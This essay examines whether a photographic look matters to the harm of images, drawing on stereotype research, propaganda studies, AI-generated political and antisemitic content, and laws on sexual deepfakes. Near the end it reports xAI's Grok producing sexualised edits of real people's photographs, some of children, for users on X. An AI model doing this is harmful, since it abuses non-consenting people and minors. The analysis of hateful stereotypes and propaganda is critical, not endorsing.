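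People who searched for images gave answers that were 0.06 more gendered on average than those of people who searched for text, who hardly differed from the control group. The difference was larger for some occupations. People who read descriptions of models rated the occupation 0.32 toward female, compared with 0.62 for people who looked at pictures. On an implicit association test, which measures unconscious bias, the image group differed significantly from the control group but not from the text group. The researchers treat this result as only suggestive.

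An effect of 0.06 is small. The uploaded pictures were 0.42 more gendered than the uploaded texts, so people's beliefs moved by about a seventh of the difference in what they had seen. But the sample was far better than those in the mascot studies, and the experiment replicated an earlier one with nearly the same design. A small effect can also reach millions of people through a search engine.

Guilbeault and colleagues found that pictures were more gendered than text, even after they accounted for whether the people in them were photographed or animated. The most likely explanation is that a picture of a person, whether a cartoon or a photograph, usually has to show the person's gender, while text can leave it out. For example, someone can write "the doctor administered the test" without mentioning whether the doctor is a man. This result concerns how common the bias is. They didn't test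 whether photographs influence viewers more than drawings do.

Some evidence suggests that pictures also have an effect beyond making gender visible. Participants who uploaded a clearly gendered picture gave more gendered answers than those who uploaded a clearly gendered text about the same occupation (0.41 versus 0.35). This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because participants chose what to upload.

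A follow-up, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found the same kind of effect for age. In nearly 1.4 million images and videos, women looked younger than men in the same occupations, although the census shows no systematic age difference. In an experiment with 459 people, googling images of occupations strengthened this bias in participants' beliefs.

AI-generated pictures also seem able to influence stereotypes. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2025) reports a preregistered survey experiment in which people saw sets of AI-made faces. Sets that included a range of races and genders reduced bias, while sets that left some groups out increased it. Labelling the faces as AI-generated made no difference, which is plausible because someone who knows that a particular doctor doesn't exist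 can still come away thinking that doctors are usually white men.

Companies that check pictures one at a time can miss stereotyping. A single picture of a male engineer is harmless, and no filter should block it. The stereotype appears across all the pictures a generator produces when people ask for engineers, so a company can find it only by testing many outputs. Whether the pictures are photorealistic or cartoons makes no obvious difference to how this testing is done.

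### Comparing a drawing with a photograph

Hardly any of this research compares the same stereotype in two styles. The fourth mascot experiment comes closest, with a cartoon, a man in costume and a historical image. Fryberg and colleagues found no significant differences among them and concluded that mascots do harm whichever form they take. But even if 40 students had looked at each picture, the margin of error for comparing two pictures would have been more than 0.4 standard deviations. The cartoon lowered students' goals by 0.23 more than the man in costume did, so its true effect could have been much worse or slightly better. The pictures also showed different figures from different institutions, so we couldn't have attributed even a significant difference to style.

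Goff and colleagues' studies of attention allow another partial comparison, because one used photographs of faces and the other used line drawings of faces. In both, drawings of apes directed attention to Black faces. But the study with line drawings also replaced the white faces with Asian ones, so the results aren't directly comparable. Cross's thesis found that the logos increased stereotyping but pictures of contemporary Native Americans did not. That could be because the people in the pictures looked real or, more likely, because they weren't dressed as warriors.

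When the harm is degradation of a group, *D*, the extra harm from the photographic version, could plausibly be positive or negative. A photograph of a Black man committing a crime can seem to be a real example of what the stereotype predicts, whereas a cartoon criminal is obviously invented. But a cartoonist can combine every element of a stereotype in one figure, and a photographer would struggle to find such a person. If exaggeration and a photographic look each add to the harm, a photorealistic caricature may be worse than any image in these experiments.

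An experiment comparing stereotyped photographs with drawings traced from them could settle whether drawings affect people as strongly as photographs do, but it would need enough participants to detect an effect as small as 0.06. Until someone runs it, there is too little evidence of equal effects to conclude that style doesn't matter. The research does support the narrower conclusion that drawn images can affect both the people they depict and the people who look at them, so companies have no good scientific reason to exempt drawings from rules on demeaning content.

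## Propaganda that does not pretend to be a recording

A cartoon can make people despise a politician or cheer for a war without convincing anyone that a camera recorded what it shows. The case against treating realism as the main variable starts from this observation and has three steps:

1. Much propaganda works by ridicule, by repetition, or by signalling which side people belong to.
2. None of these needs viewers to believe that somebody filmed the event in the picture.
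3. So a rule that removes only realistic images leaves the harm from such propaganda in place.

People who laugh at a drawing of a president in a nappy don't think he wears one, and they may share it mainly to show their friends where they stand. People find a statement more believable once they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, 2025) argues that propaganda depends heavily on this effect. With a drawing like this one, repetition makes the message more believable, for example that the president is childish, and a propagandist can repeat a message in any style.

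The first step is less secure because "works" could mean that propagandists use ridicule, which is easy to show, or that ridicule changes what people think or do, which is much harder to show. The conclusion is also modest, since a rule against realistic fakes could be worth having for the deceptions it prevents even if it does nothing about ridicule. The argument is a serious problem for such a rule only if the other harms are large, or if propagandists respond by making cartoons that serve the same purpose.

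### Why some propagandists avoid realism

Some Indian political consultants were already choosing cartoons over realistic fakes in 2024. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around their 2024 elections. In Taiwan they spoke to people who fight disinformation, such as fact-checkers and officials, and in India also to consultants, influencers and advertisers who make political content. One consultant, Ritwick Shrivastav, said his team had made an AI picture of a candidate "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it wasn't real. He thought people who understood the message did "not care whether the image is real".

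In both places, the people who fight disinformation had expected mostly deepfakes. The researchers heard about so many other uses of AI that they sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether the AI was obvious and whether the portrayal was flattering. They reserve "deepfake" for attacks that hide their use of AI, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

| Portrayal | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
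|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "Soft fake": Prime Minister Narendra Modi with religious iconography | "Auth fake": a politician's speech dubbed into other languages with permission |
| Hostile | "Deep roast": two opposition leaders' faces in a Bollywood scene about failure | "Deepfake": a US congressman's speech altered to change what he says |

An obvious fake can still be photorealistic. The Bollywood scene came from an actual film, and viewers could tell it was a joke because they knew the politicians had not acted in the film.

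Indian creators made their use of AI obvious mostly to protect themselves. They feared defamation charges, and influencers also feared losing the reputation that brought them work. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who founded an AI company, stopped making AI content for a time after a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused an outcry, and later decided to put a visible watermark on his work. Taiwan had made it a crime to share deepfakes of election candidates.

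These interviews support both sides of the dispute. The creators switched to openly synthetic images and thought they had lost nothing by it, as critics of realism-based rules would expect. But the fear of punishment also seems to have made deceptive fakes rarer, which is the purpose of a rule against them. Most of the soft fakes that replaced them probably did little harm. The interviews are likely to miss people who secretly make damaging fakes, because they have good reason not to talk to researchers. Shrivastav was also judging his own product when he said that the cartoon delivered its message.

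Daepp and colleagues conclude that the main risk "lies not in photorealism but in new efficiency gains". AI helps a small team turn text into video, work in languages its members don't speak, and post the same message in thousands of slightly different wordings. An Indian influencer explained that varied captions are harder to recognise as a paid campaign. In an experiment by Dash and colleagues that the study cites, people were more likely to see a real consensus in varied posts than in identical ones. This is good evidence that repetition matters, but the experiment used text posts and didn't test drawings. The fieldwork also predates the video generators of 2025 and 2026. Daepp and colleagues write that propagandists could often achieve photorealism with older editing methods, but at that time a convincing video of an invented event still took some skill.

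### Measured effects of a film and two radio campaigns

Economists have tested whether propaganda changes what people do by studying places it reached partly by accident. Three well-known studies take this approach, one with a film and the others with radio in Germany and Rwanda.

*The Birth of a Nation* (1915) tells a fictional story about the founding of the Ku Klux Klan. According to Broadstreet's *Propaganda and the rise of identity politics*, about ten million Americans saw it in its first two years, roughly a fifth of white adults, and some paid forty times the usual ticket price. The film toured the country for five years, reaching different counties at different times. Ang, in a paper also called *The Birth of a Nation*, found that lynchings and race riots rose sharply when the film arrived. Before the paper's publication in 2023, Harvard Kennedy School reported that counties on the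 tour were five times more likely to have a lynching or race riot after the film came, and three times more likely to have a Klan chapter.

The timing helps to rule out some other explanations. If the film had simply gone to violent counties, they should have been violent before it came as well. Timing is less useful for the Klan, which grew mostly in the 1920s, after the tour. For this question Ang used the fact that only about 60% of counties had a cinema when the film came out. A county with a cinema was more likely to get the film, and if cinemas didn't affect the Klan in any other way, a comparison of counties with and without one reveals the film's effect:

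$$\text{effect} = \frac{K_1 - K_0}{S_1 - S_0}$$

*K* is the share of counties with a Klan chapter and *S* is the share that showed the film, with 1 marking counties that had a cinema and 0 marking those that didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of counties with a cinema had a chapter and 50% showed the film, compared with 25% and 5% of counties without one. The estimated effect of the film is then to raise the chance of a chapter by 15/45, or 33 percentage points. But cinemas were more common in towns, where the Klan may have found it easier to recruit anyway. If that accounts for 5 of the 15 points, the true effect is 22 points. Dividing by 45% more than doubles any such error, so the estimate depends heavily on how well the researcher has allowed for other differences between the counties.

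Kaestner's *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"* (2023) re-examined all three of Ang's main claims, about violence soon after a screening, Klan chapters by 1930, and hate crimes and hate groups in the twenty-first century. The claim about violence seems the easiest to defend, since few other causes would have followed the film's schedule from county to county. The claim about the twenty-first century is the hardest, because counties that had a cinema in 1914 have differed from their neighbours in many other ways since then.

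The film may have strengthened a sense of belonging as well as hatred, since a shared enemy could make White Northerners and Southerners feel like one nation again. In *Reconciliation Narratives*, Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues (2023) studied how the spread of the "Lost Cause", the racist retelling of the Civil War that the film popularised, moved people towards national reunification as well as racial discrimination.

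Audiences knew that they were watching actors, including white actors in blackface, and not a recording of the real Klan. But many probably believed that events like those in the film had taken place, and the photographic look may have helped persuade them. The film therefore shows that propaganda can do great damage without posing as a recording, but it does not show that a drawn version would have done as much.

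*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), by Maja Adena, Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues, compares places where the terrain and the distance to a transmitter allowed good radio reception with places where they did not. Until January 1933 the Weimar government controlled the radio and kept the Nazis off it, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where reception was good. Once the Nazis controlled the transmitters, the effect reversed within weeks. The study's design is unusually convincing because a lasting difference between the places, such as wealth, can't easily explain why good reception first hurt the Nazis and then helped them.

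Nazi broadcasts also led more people in some places to denounce Jews to the authorities. The effect was strongest where antisemitism had a long history. Where antisemitism had been weak, the broadcasts reduced support for the Nazis' message. The propaganda apparently did more to encourage people who were already hostile than to win over others.

David Yanagizawa-Drott compared Rwandan villages that could receive RTLM, a radio station that called for violence against Tutsi, with nearby villages where hills blocked the signal. *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) estimates that the station caused about 10% of the participation in the genocide, or some 51,000 perpetrators. Much of the effect on militias came through neighbouring villages, as people who heard the broadcasts drew in others who didn't.

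Other researchers doubt that the station mattered this much. The political scientist Scott Straus had interviewed about 200 convicted perpetrators, and most said they joined because neighbours or local leaders recruited them in person. He also found that the pattern of the violence did not match the broadcasts well. In 2018 Gordon Danning questioned how much anyone can conclude from data that show where a station was available but not who listened. The estimate also measures participation by later prosecutions, and villages may have differed in how eagerly they prosecuted. Yanagizawa-Drott's comparison is better suited to measuring a cause than interviews with prisoners, who may prefer to blame whoever recruited them. But Straus's interviews are a good reason to treat 10% as a rough figure.

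Both radio studies concern sound, so they can't be used to compare drawings with photographs. Nor can they separate the effects of ridicule from those of other methods, because both stations also made false claims and spoke with the authority of powerful people. An order to attack, or a warning that the enemy is coming, may affect listeners very differently from a joke. No study of this quality exists for the drawings in *Der Stürmer* or *Kangura*.

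### Cartoon advertisements and antisemitic posts

AI has made animated propaganda cheap enough for a supplement company to use. *The new frontier for ads is racist cartoon AI musical microdrama* (Andrew, CNN, October 2026) reports that Resilia, which sells garlic capsules, had launched more than 8,000 ads through Google in a year and a half. About 7,000 of them were on YouTube, and roughly 480 more were running on Meta's platforms.

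In one ad, a cartoon landscaper sings about sleeping with the wife of a Jewish billionaire heir and learning that the family's secret of long life is aged garlic. The ad lasts about seven minutes and doesn't name the product until the seventh minute. Others feature a Black woman in her fifties whose husband cheated on her after she gained weight, and "loud" Greek and Italian cruise passengers who eat constantly and stay slim. Many of the ads use such characters, but Andrew doesn't say how many, so the 8,000 figure measures the campaign's size, not the number of ads that contain an ethnic stereotype.

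Resilia is presumably trying to sell garlic and has no obvious interest in making anyone dislike Jews. The stereotype of rich Jews who keep valuable knowledge to themselves is a quick way to make a secret remedy sound plausible, because many viewers already know it. Viewers who buy the capsules help pay for the next version of the story. It is unclear whether viewers also come to believe the stereotype a little more, though the illusory truth effect gives some reason to expect it.

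A cartoon can also deceive customers about the product. Viewers know the cartoon landscaper doesn't exist but may still conclude that garlic makes people live longer. YouTube exempts animation from its disclosure rule, but an AI label wouldn't correct this mistake anyway.

Resilia's campaign isn't the only case. *AI-generated ads raise fresh concerns over racist online content* (Ramesh, 2026) describes an AI-generated YouTube ad for a self-improvement app that mocked people's accents. The games publisher Finji alleged that TikTok had run racist and sexist AI versions of its ads without permission, though TikTok disputed parts of this account. Google's advertising policies already prohibit ads that promote hate, discrimination or harmful stereotypes, whatever their style. If Resilia's ads break those policies, the problem is how ads are reviewed, not a rule that covers only realistic images.

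CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism*, a 2026 report by an organisation that monitors antisemitism online, gives a better idea of how well platforms enforce such rules. CyberWell collected 307 AI-generated posts from January 2025 to February 2026 that it confirmed were antisemitic. Together they had over 30 million views and 2.8 million interactions. A third depicted Jews as greedy or obsessed with money, the stereotype that *Der Stürmer* drew. Just over a fifth mocked or distorted the Holocaust, and about as many contained violent rhetoric in response to events.

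The platforms eventually removed 63.5% of the posts, but removal rates varied widely. CyberWell gives percentages, and the post counts in the table are the whole numbers that fit them.

| Company | Posts | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 110 | 97 | 88.2% |
| Meta | 115 | 77 | 67% |
| YouTube | 57 | 16 | 28.1% |
| X | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| All | 307 | 195 | 63.5% |

The overall removal rate depends heavily on where CyberWell found the posts. If each company had hosted a quarter of them, the same company removal rates would have averaged 51%. The figure for X is based on only 25 posts. CyberWell warns against reading too much into the overall rate, partly because the collection contained a lot of violent material, which platforms remove more readily than other hate speech. Platforms also often removed posts late, after some that glorified or incited violence had received hundreds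 of thousands or even millions of views.

The posts that stayed online typically relied on humour, coded language or stereotypes, and some carried a disclaimer such as "#satire". A joke about a greedy rabbi takes more judgment to recognise as hateful than a call to kill Jews, and some people will defend it as comedy. Even if a platform stopped relying on realism and judged only content, someone would still have to recognise that the joke fell under the ban on hateful content.

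These figures measure reach and enforcement, not the posts' effect on viewers. CyberWell searched for antisemitic posts, so we can't use its sample to estimate what share of AI-generated content is antisemitic. Nearly all the posts date from June 2025 or later, which CyberWell takes as a sign of a sharp increase. That may well be right, but older posts are also harder to find, especially if a platform has already removed them. The 30 million views include repeat views and views by people who were disgusted or scrolled on after a second. The figures also don't separate photorealistic posts from drawn ones, so they give no estimate of *D*, the extra harm from a photographic look.

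### Toy soldiers and a sitcom parody

Governments and their supporters used openly synthetic video in the war that began with Israeli and US strikes on Iran in early 2026. The best-known examples look like scenes from a Lego film. *Slopaganda Comes of Age* (Al Yafai, 2026) describes one called "Khamenei again", in which a toy Donald Trump gambles in a casino, drifts above a graveyard of sunken American ships and sinks into a pile of Epstein files while a rapper taunts him. RTÉ's *Slopaganda* describes another, in which Trump stands on a chessboard in a king's crown, surrounded by soldiers, as the lyrics accuse him of sending them to be slaughtered.

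The Iranian group Explosive Media produced many of these videos. EBU Spotlight's *Slopaganda* reports that Iranian embassies and friendly influencers helped spread such content, and that Iran was exploiting Trump's feud with Pope Leo XIV and public unease about the Epstein files. Al Yafai reports millions of views, while Newswav's *Iran's AI memes are reaching people who don't follow the news* reports billions. Counting every copy on every platform might explain part of the difference, but the gap is so large that neither figure is a strong basis for conclusions.

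Realistic fakes spread during the same war. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* reports that AI videos of invented attacks gained millions of views in the first two weeks. A photographic look wasn't necessary to reach a huge audience, but the two kinds of video were useful for different things. Unlike a toy city on fire, a realistic video of Tel Aviv in flames can make people fear for relatives there. The toy videos could make the American president look ridiculous and Iran look stronger than it was. Even the toy videos may create false beliefs, because someone who laughs at the sunken ships may come away thinking that Iran has sunk some.

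American officials also made propaganda from genuine recordings. *Lego To Deepfakes* (Alfano and Klincewicz, 2026) recounts that, a week after the first strikes, the White House posted real footage of American attacks mixed with clips from films, television series, video games and anime. If the post was objectionable, it was because it presented people's deaths as entertainment, which a rule about synthetic realism does not address.

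In July 2026 the White House posted an AI parody of the animated comedy *Rick and Morty* featuring Trump. Euronews' *White House's Rick and Morty AI parody featuring Donald Trump* (2026) reported a strong backlash. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former congresswoman and former Trump ally, responded that "People can't afford gas, groceries, rent, and healthcare". Her complaint was about the government's priorities and would have applied equally to a parody with live actors.

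Such posts can also offend the people they are meant to please. In April Trump posted an AI image of himself in the likeness of Jesus, healing a man, and the post disappeared after criticism from prominent conservatives as well as opponents. Trump said he had thought it showed him as a doctor. Al Yafai concludes that Trump's base has begun to take his AI posts literally, but people could be angry without doing so. A Christian can know that the picture depicts nothing that happened and still find it blasphemous, as many Muslims found the Danish cartoons.

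The media scholar Alice Marwick thinks the American right likes AI images because they make its ideas visible at once. "If you can prompt a right-wing fantasy, perhaps you can create it," Marwick wrote in The Bulwark, as quoted in Raw Story's *Right-wing fantasy* (2026). Examples include a fake magazine cover showing Trump as king and a video of an improbably flawless pilates class cheering for a Republican candidate. Some of these pictures imitate photographs, but they are closer to advertising than to evidence. They show supporters a world they would like to live in, and a painted poster could do the same.

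### Slopaganda and the people who already agree

The Lego videos popularized the word "slopaganda", which Klincewicz and colleagues had formed from "slop" and "propaganda". Oxford University Press made it its word of the year for 2026. Klincewicz and colleagues define it as unwanted AI-generated content spread to manipulate beliefs for a political purpose. They argue that it differs from older propaganda in how much of it people can make, how quickly it spreads and how closely they can tailor it to each viewer. A newspaper looks the same to every reader, but someone using a generator can make one version for people worried about crime and another for people worried about vaccines.

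By this definition the garlic ads aren't slopaganda, because they have no political purpose. Single posts from famous accounts don't count either. Klincewicz and colleagues exclude Trump's 2024 post of AI images suggesting that Taylor Swift had endorsed him, since it relied on his large audience rather than on mass production or targeting. On that reasoning the *Rick and Morty* parody alone isn't slopaganda, though dozens of AI posts from the same accounts come closer.

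The argument for taking slopaganda seriously is that small effects can matter in very large populations. People remember threatening and unpleasant material well, accept what fits their existing views, and often go on using information after learning that it is false. A stream of targeted pictures that exploits all these tendencies might sway only a few people in a thousand, but that could decide a close election. None of these tendencies depends on a photographic look. However, the evidence for each comes mostly from other kinds of material, and Klincewicz and colleagues admit researchers still need to find out how frequent AI-generated messages interact with everything else that persuades people. They also think the panic over Cambridge Analytica, the firm that promised to target voters by personality in 2016, was unjustified.

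Alfano and Klincewicz changed the emphasis when they wrote about the Iran war. In the version that News Arena India (2026) published, slopaganda is "expressive and emblematic of feelings and emotions" and creates associations instead of aiming for accuracy. This describes the Lego videos much better than the original theory does. Everyone saw the same toy Trump, so personal targeting can't explain the videos' success. But the worry about the videos was that they manipulate people's beliefs, and that is less clear if they mainly express feelings.

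Sceptics can therefore reply that such material mostly entertains people who already agree with it. Someone who shares a video of Trump sinking into the Epstein files probably disliked him beforehand. The political scientist Jacob Neiheisel made a similar point about the White House's deportation memes.

The evidence for this reply is indirect. In *The Meme Is the Message*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 239,526 Instagram images about the US presidential election, posted from April to August 2024. Memes got more likes and comments than other posts, by 0.25 to 0.35 standard deviations, while AI-generated images got fewer unless they were also memes. So a familiar joke format seems to have mattered more to users than how the picture was made. Chang and colleagues also cite experiments in which political memes had minimal effects, even over a longer period, and annoyed some committed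 partisans. If memes hardly change viewers' opinions, the likes may show only that viewers approved of them.

However, likes are a poor measure of influence in either direction, and the AI result may not be reliable. The researchers used software to identify synthetic images, and in manual checks, their automatic labels were 85 to 92% accurate. The software labeled only about 5% of the images in the collection as AI. If it wrongly flagged even 5% of real photographs, most of the "AI images" would be real.

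The same data also complicate Marwick's view that AI images are used mainly by the right. In 2024 the images were most common in posts that supported Democrats (16%) or attacked Democrats (15.5%), and rarest in posts that supported Republicans (11%). Habits may have changed since Trump returned to office. But people in both camps used the images to praise their own side and mock the other, as the argument against realism describes.

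The sceptics' reply may not apply to the Iranian videos. One argument, published on Newswav, is that they reach people who don't follow the news at all and so have fewer settled opinions about the war. Such a viewer might hear about the war that week mainly through a catchy song about a president who wastes soldiers' lives. That is plausible, but the videos may reach undecided people without persuading them, and the experiments on memes suggest that persuasion is rare.

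Propaganda can do harm even if everyone who enjoys it was already convinced. In Germany, Nazi radio produced the most denunciations where antisemitism was already strong. People there may have needed to hear only that others shared their dislike of Jews and that the government would approve if they acted on it. A stream of popular jokes about a minority can suggest that many people dislike that minority, and if the jokes come from an official account, they can also suggest that the government would approve of acting on that dislike.

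Klincewicz and colleagues distinguish between people who commit abuses, officials who authorise them and leaders who direct the whole effort. In their account, the officials needn't believe the propaganda as long as it gives them something plausible to cite. A realistic fake probably suits this purpose better, because an official who wants to justify a raid can cite what looks like footage of armed migrants but would look foolish citing a cartoon. For the people who carry out the raid, a cartoon that makes the targets contemptible may work just as well.

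How dangerous this propaganda is depends on what its audience can do. German listeners could denounce a neighbour, and Rwandan listeners could join a militia that was already killing people. Most Americans who laugh at a Lego version of Trump can only vote against him, which is legitimate. The danger is greater when the target is a group that people can easily attack, and one video can target both such a group and powerful politicians. Newswav's article says that the Lego videos mock Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu but also include antisemitic tropes. A moderator who approves the videos as political satire may miss those tropes.

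If repetition causes most of the harm, an AI company that checks pictures one at a time will miss it, as it would miss the stereotyping of occupations. The company could instead look for accounts that produce thousands of variations on the same insult, in any style. That would find a campaign like Resilia's, but the company would also need to check the content, because a children's cartoon studio also makes thousands of similar videos.

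## Sexual images of real people and of children

Making a sexual picture of a real person without permission mainly wrongs the person shown, so such pictures are a good test of whether an image must look like a photograph to violate someone. Hardly anybody defends them, but people disagree about why they are wrong, and the reason determines whether a drawing of the same person would be wrong too.

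### Deception or missing consent

People may mistake a sexual deepfake for a real recording and then think less of the victim or refuse to hire them. If that were the only harm, a clear label would prevent most of it.

De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, treats deception as only one of three factors in whether a deepfake is wrong, along with whether the person shown would object and what the maker intended. De Ruiter gives the most weight to the person's objection, and argues that a sexual deepfake wrongs its target even if nobody else ever sees it.

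The argument starts from Immanuel Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means to our own ends. That principle covers every way of using people against their will, so it can't explain what is special about a face. De Ruiter therefore adds the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea that people are their bodies, rather than having them. Other people know us mainly through our face and voice, so putting someone's face into a scene they would reject interferes with who they are to others. De Ruiter quotes a victim, Kate, who desperately wanted to say "That's not me!"

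Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, describe three harms to the target, which depend on realism to different degrees. They call the sexual one "virtual domination", in which the maker treats a particular woman as a toy to pose at will. Nobody has to believe the image is real, so in principle a drawing could cause the same harm.

Another is illocutionary harm, the forced denial in Bariach and colleagues' taxonomy. Rini and Cohen illustrate it with a probably untrue story that Lyndon Johnson spread an obscene rumour about an opponent, knowing that nobody would believe it, just to make him deny it. A rumour can force a denial without a picture, but Rini and Cohen think that a more lifelike fake puts more pressure on the victim to respond.

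The remaining harm occurs when people see fakes of themselves. Rini and Cohen cite an experiment in which people saw doctored footage of themselves cheating in a gambling game, and some signed false confessions. A long series of such fakes could make people doubt their own memories. This harm requires realism, because a cartoon wouldn't make anyone doubt their memory.

Other philosophers rely even less on a deepfake's effects to explain why it is wrong. In *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, Benn asks why people can object to the mere production of sexual deepfakes from their pictures. Benn's answer, as Stone summarises it in *Claire Benn on Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, is that using anyone's likeness in this way requires permission. *Deepfakes at face value* likewise argues that a deepfake can be wrong without causing harm, because people have a legitimate interest in deciding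 how others may use their image.

### A drawing of a colleague and a photograph of nobody

These views differ on two test cases. In one, an office worker passes round a recognisable sexual drawing of a colleague. In the other, someone generates a photorealistic sexual image of an adult who doesn't exist.

| Picture | If the wrong is deceiving viewers | If it is hyper-realistic footage the person would reject (de Ruiter) | If it is using a likeness without permission |
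|---|---|---|---|
| Photographic fake of a real adult, no label | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| The same fake, clearly labelled | Mostly acceptable | Wrong | Wrong |
| Recognisable drawing of a real adult | Acceptable | Outside the right | Wrong |
| Photographic image of an invented adult | Acceptable unless someone passes it off as real | No one to object | No one to ask |

The deception view is wrong about the drawing. The colleague has good reason to feel humiliated, and learning that nobody had mistaken the drawing for a photograph would be no comfort. De Ruiter's position is less clear. The right de Ruiter proposes covers only hyper-realistic images, but the Kantian part of the argument applies to the drawing too, because its maker also uses the colleague against their will.

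De Ruiter has some reason for the limit. Kate said that a Photoshop picture can be obviously fake, but seeing her own face react and move made her panic. That suggests realism makes the experience worse, though she is only one person comparing a still with a video. Her account also doesn't show that a drawing doesn't wrong the person it depicts.

The permission view handles the drawing better, but it would forbid too much if only consent counted. Political cartoonists have often drawn rulers naked without their consent. The judges in the *Kangura* trial treated the paper's naked cartoons of the prime minister as comment on a public figure. De Ruiter includes intent because telling a satirist from a bully requires considering the picture's purpose as well as whether its subject agreed.

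Sexual images of invented adults are the easier case because the maker hasn't used anyone's likeness. Such an image may still resemble a real person by accident, and a likeness doesn't need a face. Bariach and colleagues describe a lawsuit by a man who said the rapper Cardi B had put his back tattoos on a model in a lewd pose on an album cover. Many sexual images of invented women may also, together, degrade women as a group. But without a real person's likeness, even a photorealistic image lacks most of what makes a sexual deepfake wrong.

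### Whether a label makes it better

For the main study in *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) asked a representative sample of American adults to judge deepfake videos made without the subject's consent. People considered the pornographic videos extremely harmful, and most wanted criminal penalties for the makers. Labelling a pornographic video as fictional didn't make people think it less wrong. They judged other deepfakes substantially less harshly if the videos were labelled or didn't show something inherently defamatory, such as illegal drug use.

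In a follow-up, people judged making and spreading deepfake pornography to be as harmful as spreading genuine intimate pictures without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. This is consistent with people objecting to the sexual use of someone who hasn't agreed to it. The result is hard to explain as an objection to deception, since the genuine pictures deceive nobody.

These studies measure moral judgements, not what happens to victims. If people already rated the unlabelled pornographic videos near the top of the scale, there may have been little room for the label's effect to show. Every video was a deepfake, so we can't infer from the results how people would judge a drawing. The results do show that most people don't apply the same reasoning to sexual and political fakes, which is a problem for any policy that relies on disclosure for both.

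Other, less systematic evidence suggests that victims suffer even when everyone knows a picture is fake. Fisher (2026), in *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm*, writes that many women were severely distressed by the chatbot Grok's edits of their photographs, though viewers knew the images were not genuine. Mahr (2026), a technology researcher, argues that sexual deepfakes are "technologies of power" and criticises news coverage for treating deepfakes mainly as a problem of misinformation. Both argue from known cases, all of which involve realistic images.

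### How the law defines a forgery

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a U.S. federal crime to publish online a sexual "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult without their consent. An image counts as a forgery only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". Prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm, which can be psychological. The Act exempts depictions that are a matter of public concern, which leaves some room for satire.

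Lack of consent is thus the core of the offence, but it matters only if the image is realistic enough. The colleague's drawing falls outside the offence, and a clumsy fake might too, even though neither victim consented. It is unclear whether the offence covers labelled fakes. If "as a whole" includes a large caption stating that AI made the picture, a publisher could argue that no reasonable person would confuse it with a recording. Courts may well reject that argument by looking only at the depiction itself. If they accept it, the label would become a defence, even though Kugler and Pace's participants thought labelling made no difference.

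The Act punishes publishing a forgery as severely as publishing a genuine image, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult. Threatening to publish a genuine image of an adult also carries up to two years, but threatening to publish a forgery of one carries up to 18 months. The Act doesn't punish someone who makes a forgery and never publishes it, so it doesn't address the wrong that concerns Benn. *Congress’s Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, an article from the National Association of Attorneys General, notes that the Act also doesn't expressly let victims sue.

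Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) raised doubt about whether this duty covers forgeries, because the relevant part of the Act mentions "intimate visual depictions" but not forgeries. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the duty, tells the public that it includes deepfakes, according to Hays Post's *Was your intimate image shared online without your consent?* (2026). Newsroom America reported that the commission sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May. If the commission's reading is right, the duty might even cover pictures too crude to count as forgeries, since only the definition of a forgery requires an image to be indistinguishable from a real one.

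French law comes closer to the public's view. France's general offence of publishing a deepfake doesn't apply if the AI origin is obvious or the publisher states it. In 2024 France added a separate offence for sexual deepfakes without that exception. British law on sharing intimate images covers pictures that appear to be photographs or films. This test is looser than the American one but still excludes drawings.

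Legislators have legitimate reasons to require realism. A criminal law has to give people fair notice of what it forbids, and a ban on every sexual drawing of a real person would also cover illustrations in novels and rude cartoons of presidents. A company setting rules for its image generator can't send anyone to prison, so it can refuse to produce a sexual drawing of a user's colleague without deciding what the criminal law should forbid.

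### Grok's edits of real photographs

Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X began asking xAI's Grok to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. Some of the photographs showed children. Masnick (2026) recounts on the technology blog Techdirt that Elon Musk joined in by having Grok put Musk's head on a picture of a man in a bikini, and called the result "perfect". Musk had chosen to have his own image altered, but the women whose photographs strangers altered had not agreed to it. The two kinds of picture could be equally realistic, so realism can't explain why one was a joke and the other was abuse.

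Deception doesn't explain it well either. Users often made their requests publicly, and Grok posted the edited picture in reply, so anyone reading the exchange could see where the picture came from. This disclosed the edit more clearly than most labels do, but it did little for the people shown. A copy could still mislead people later if it circulated without the exchange.

X at first focused on users, announcing through its safety account that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Later in January it limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. After further criticism, it said it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. This restriction depends on whether the person is real and what the edit does, much like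 the current ban on undressing real people in the company's acceptable use policy.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Authorities in France and India also began inquiries, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In October, it published an update on the Grok case in *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026).

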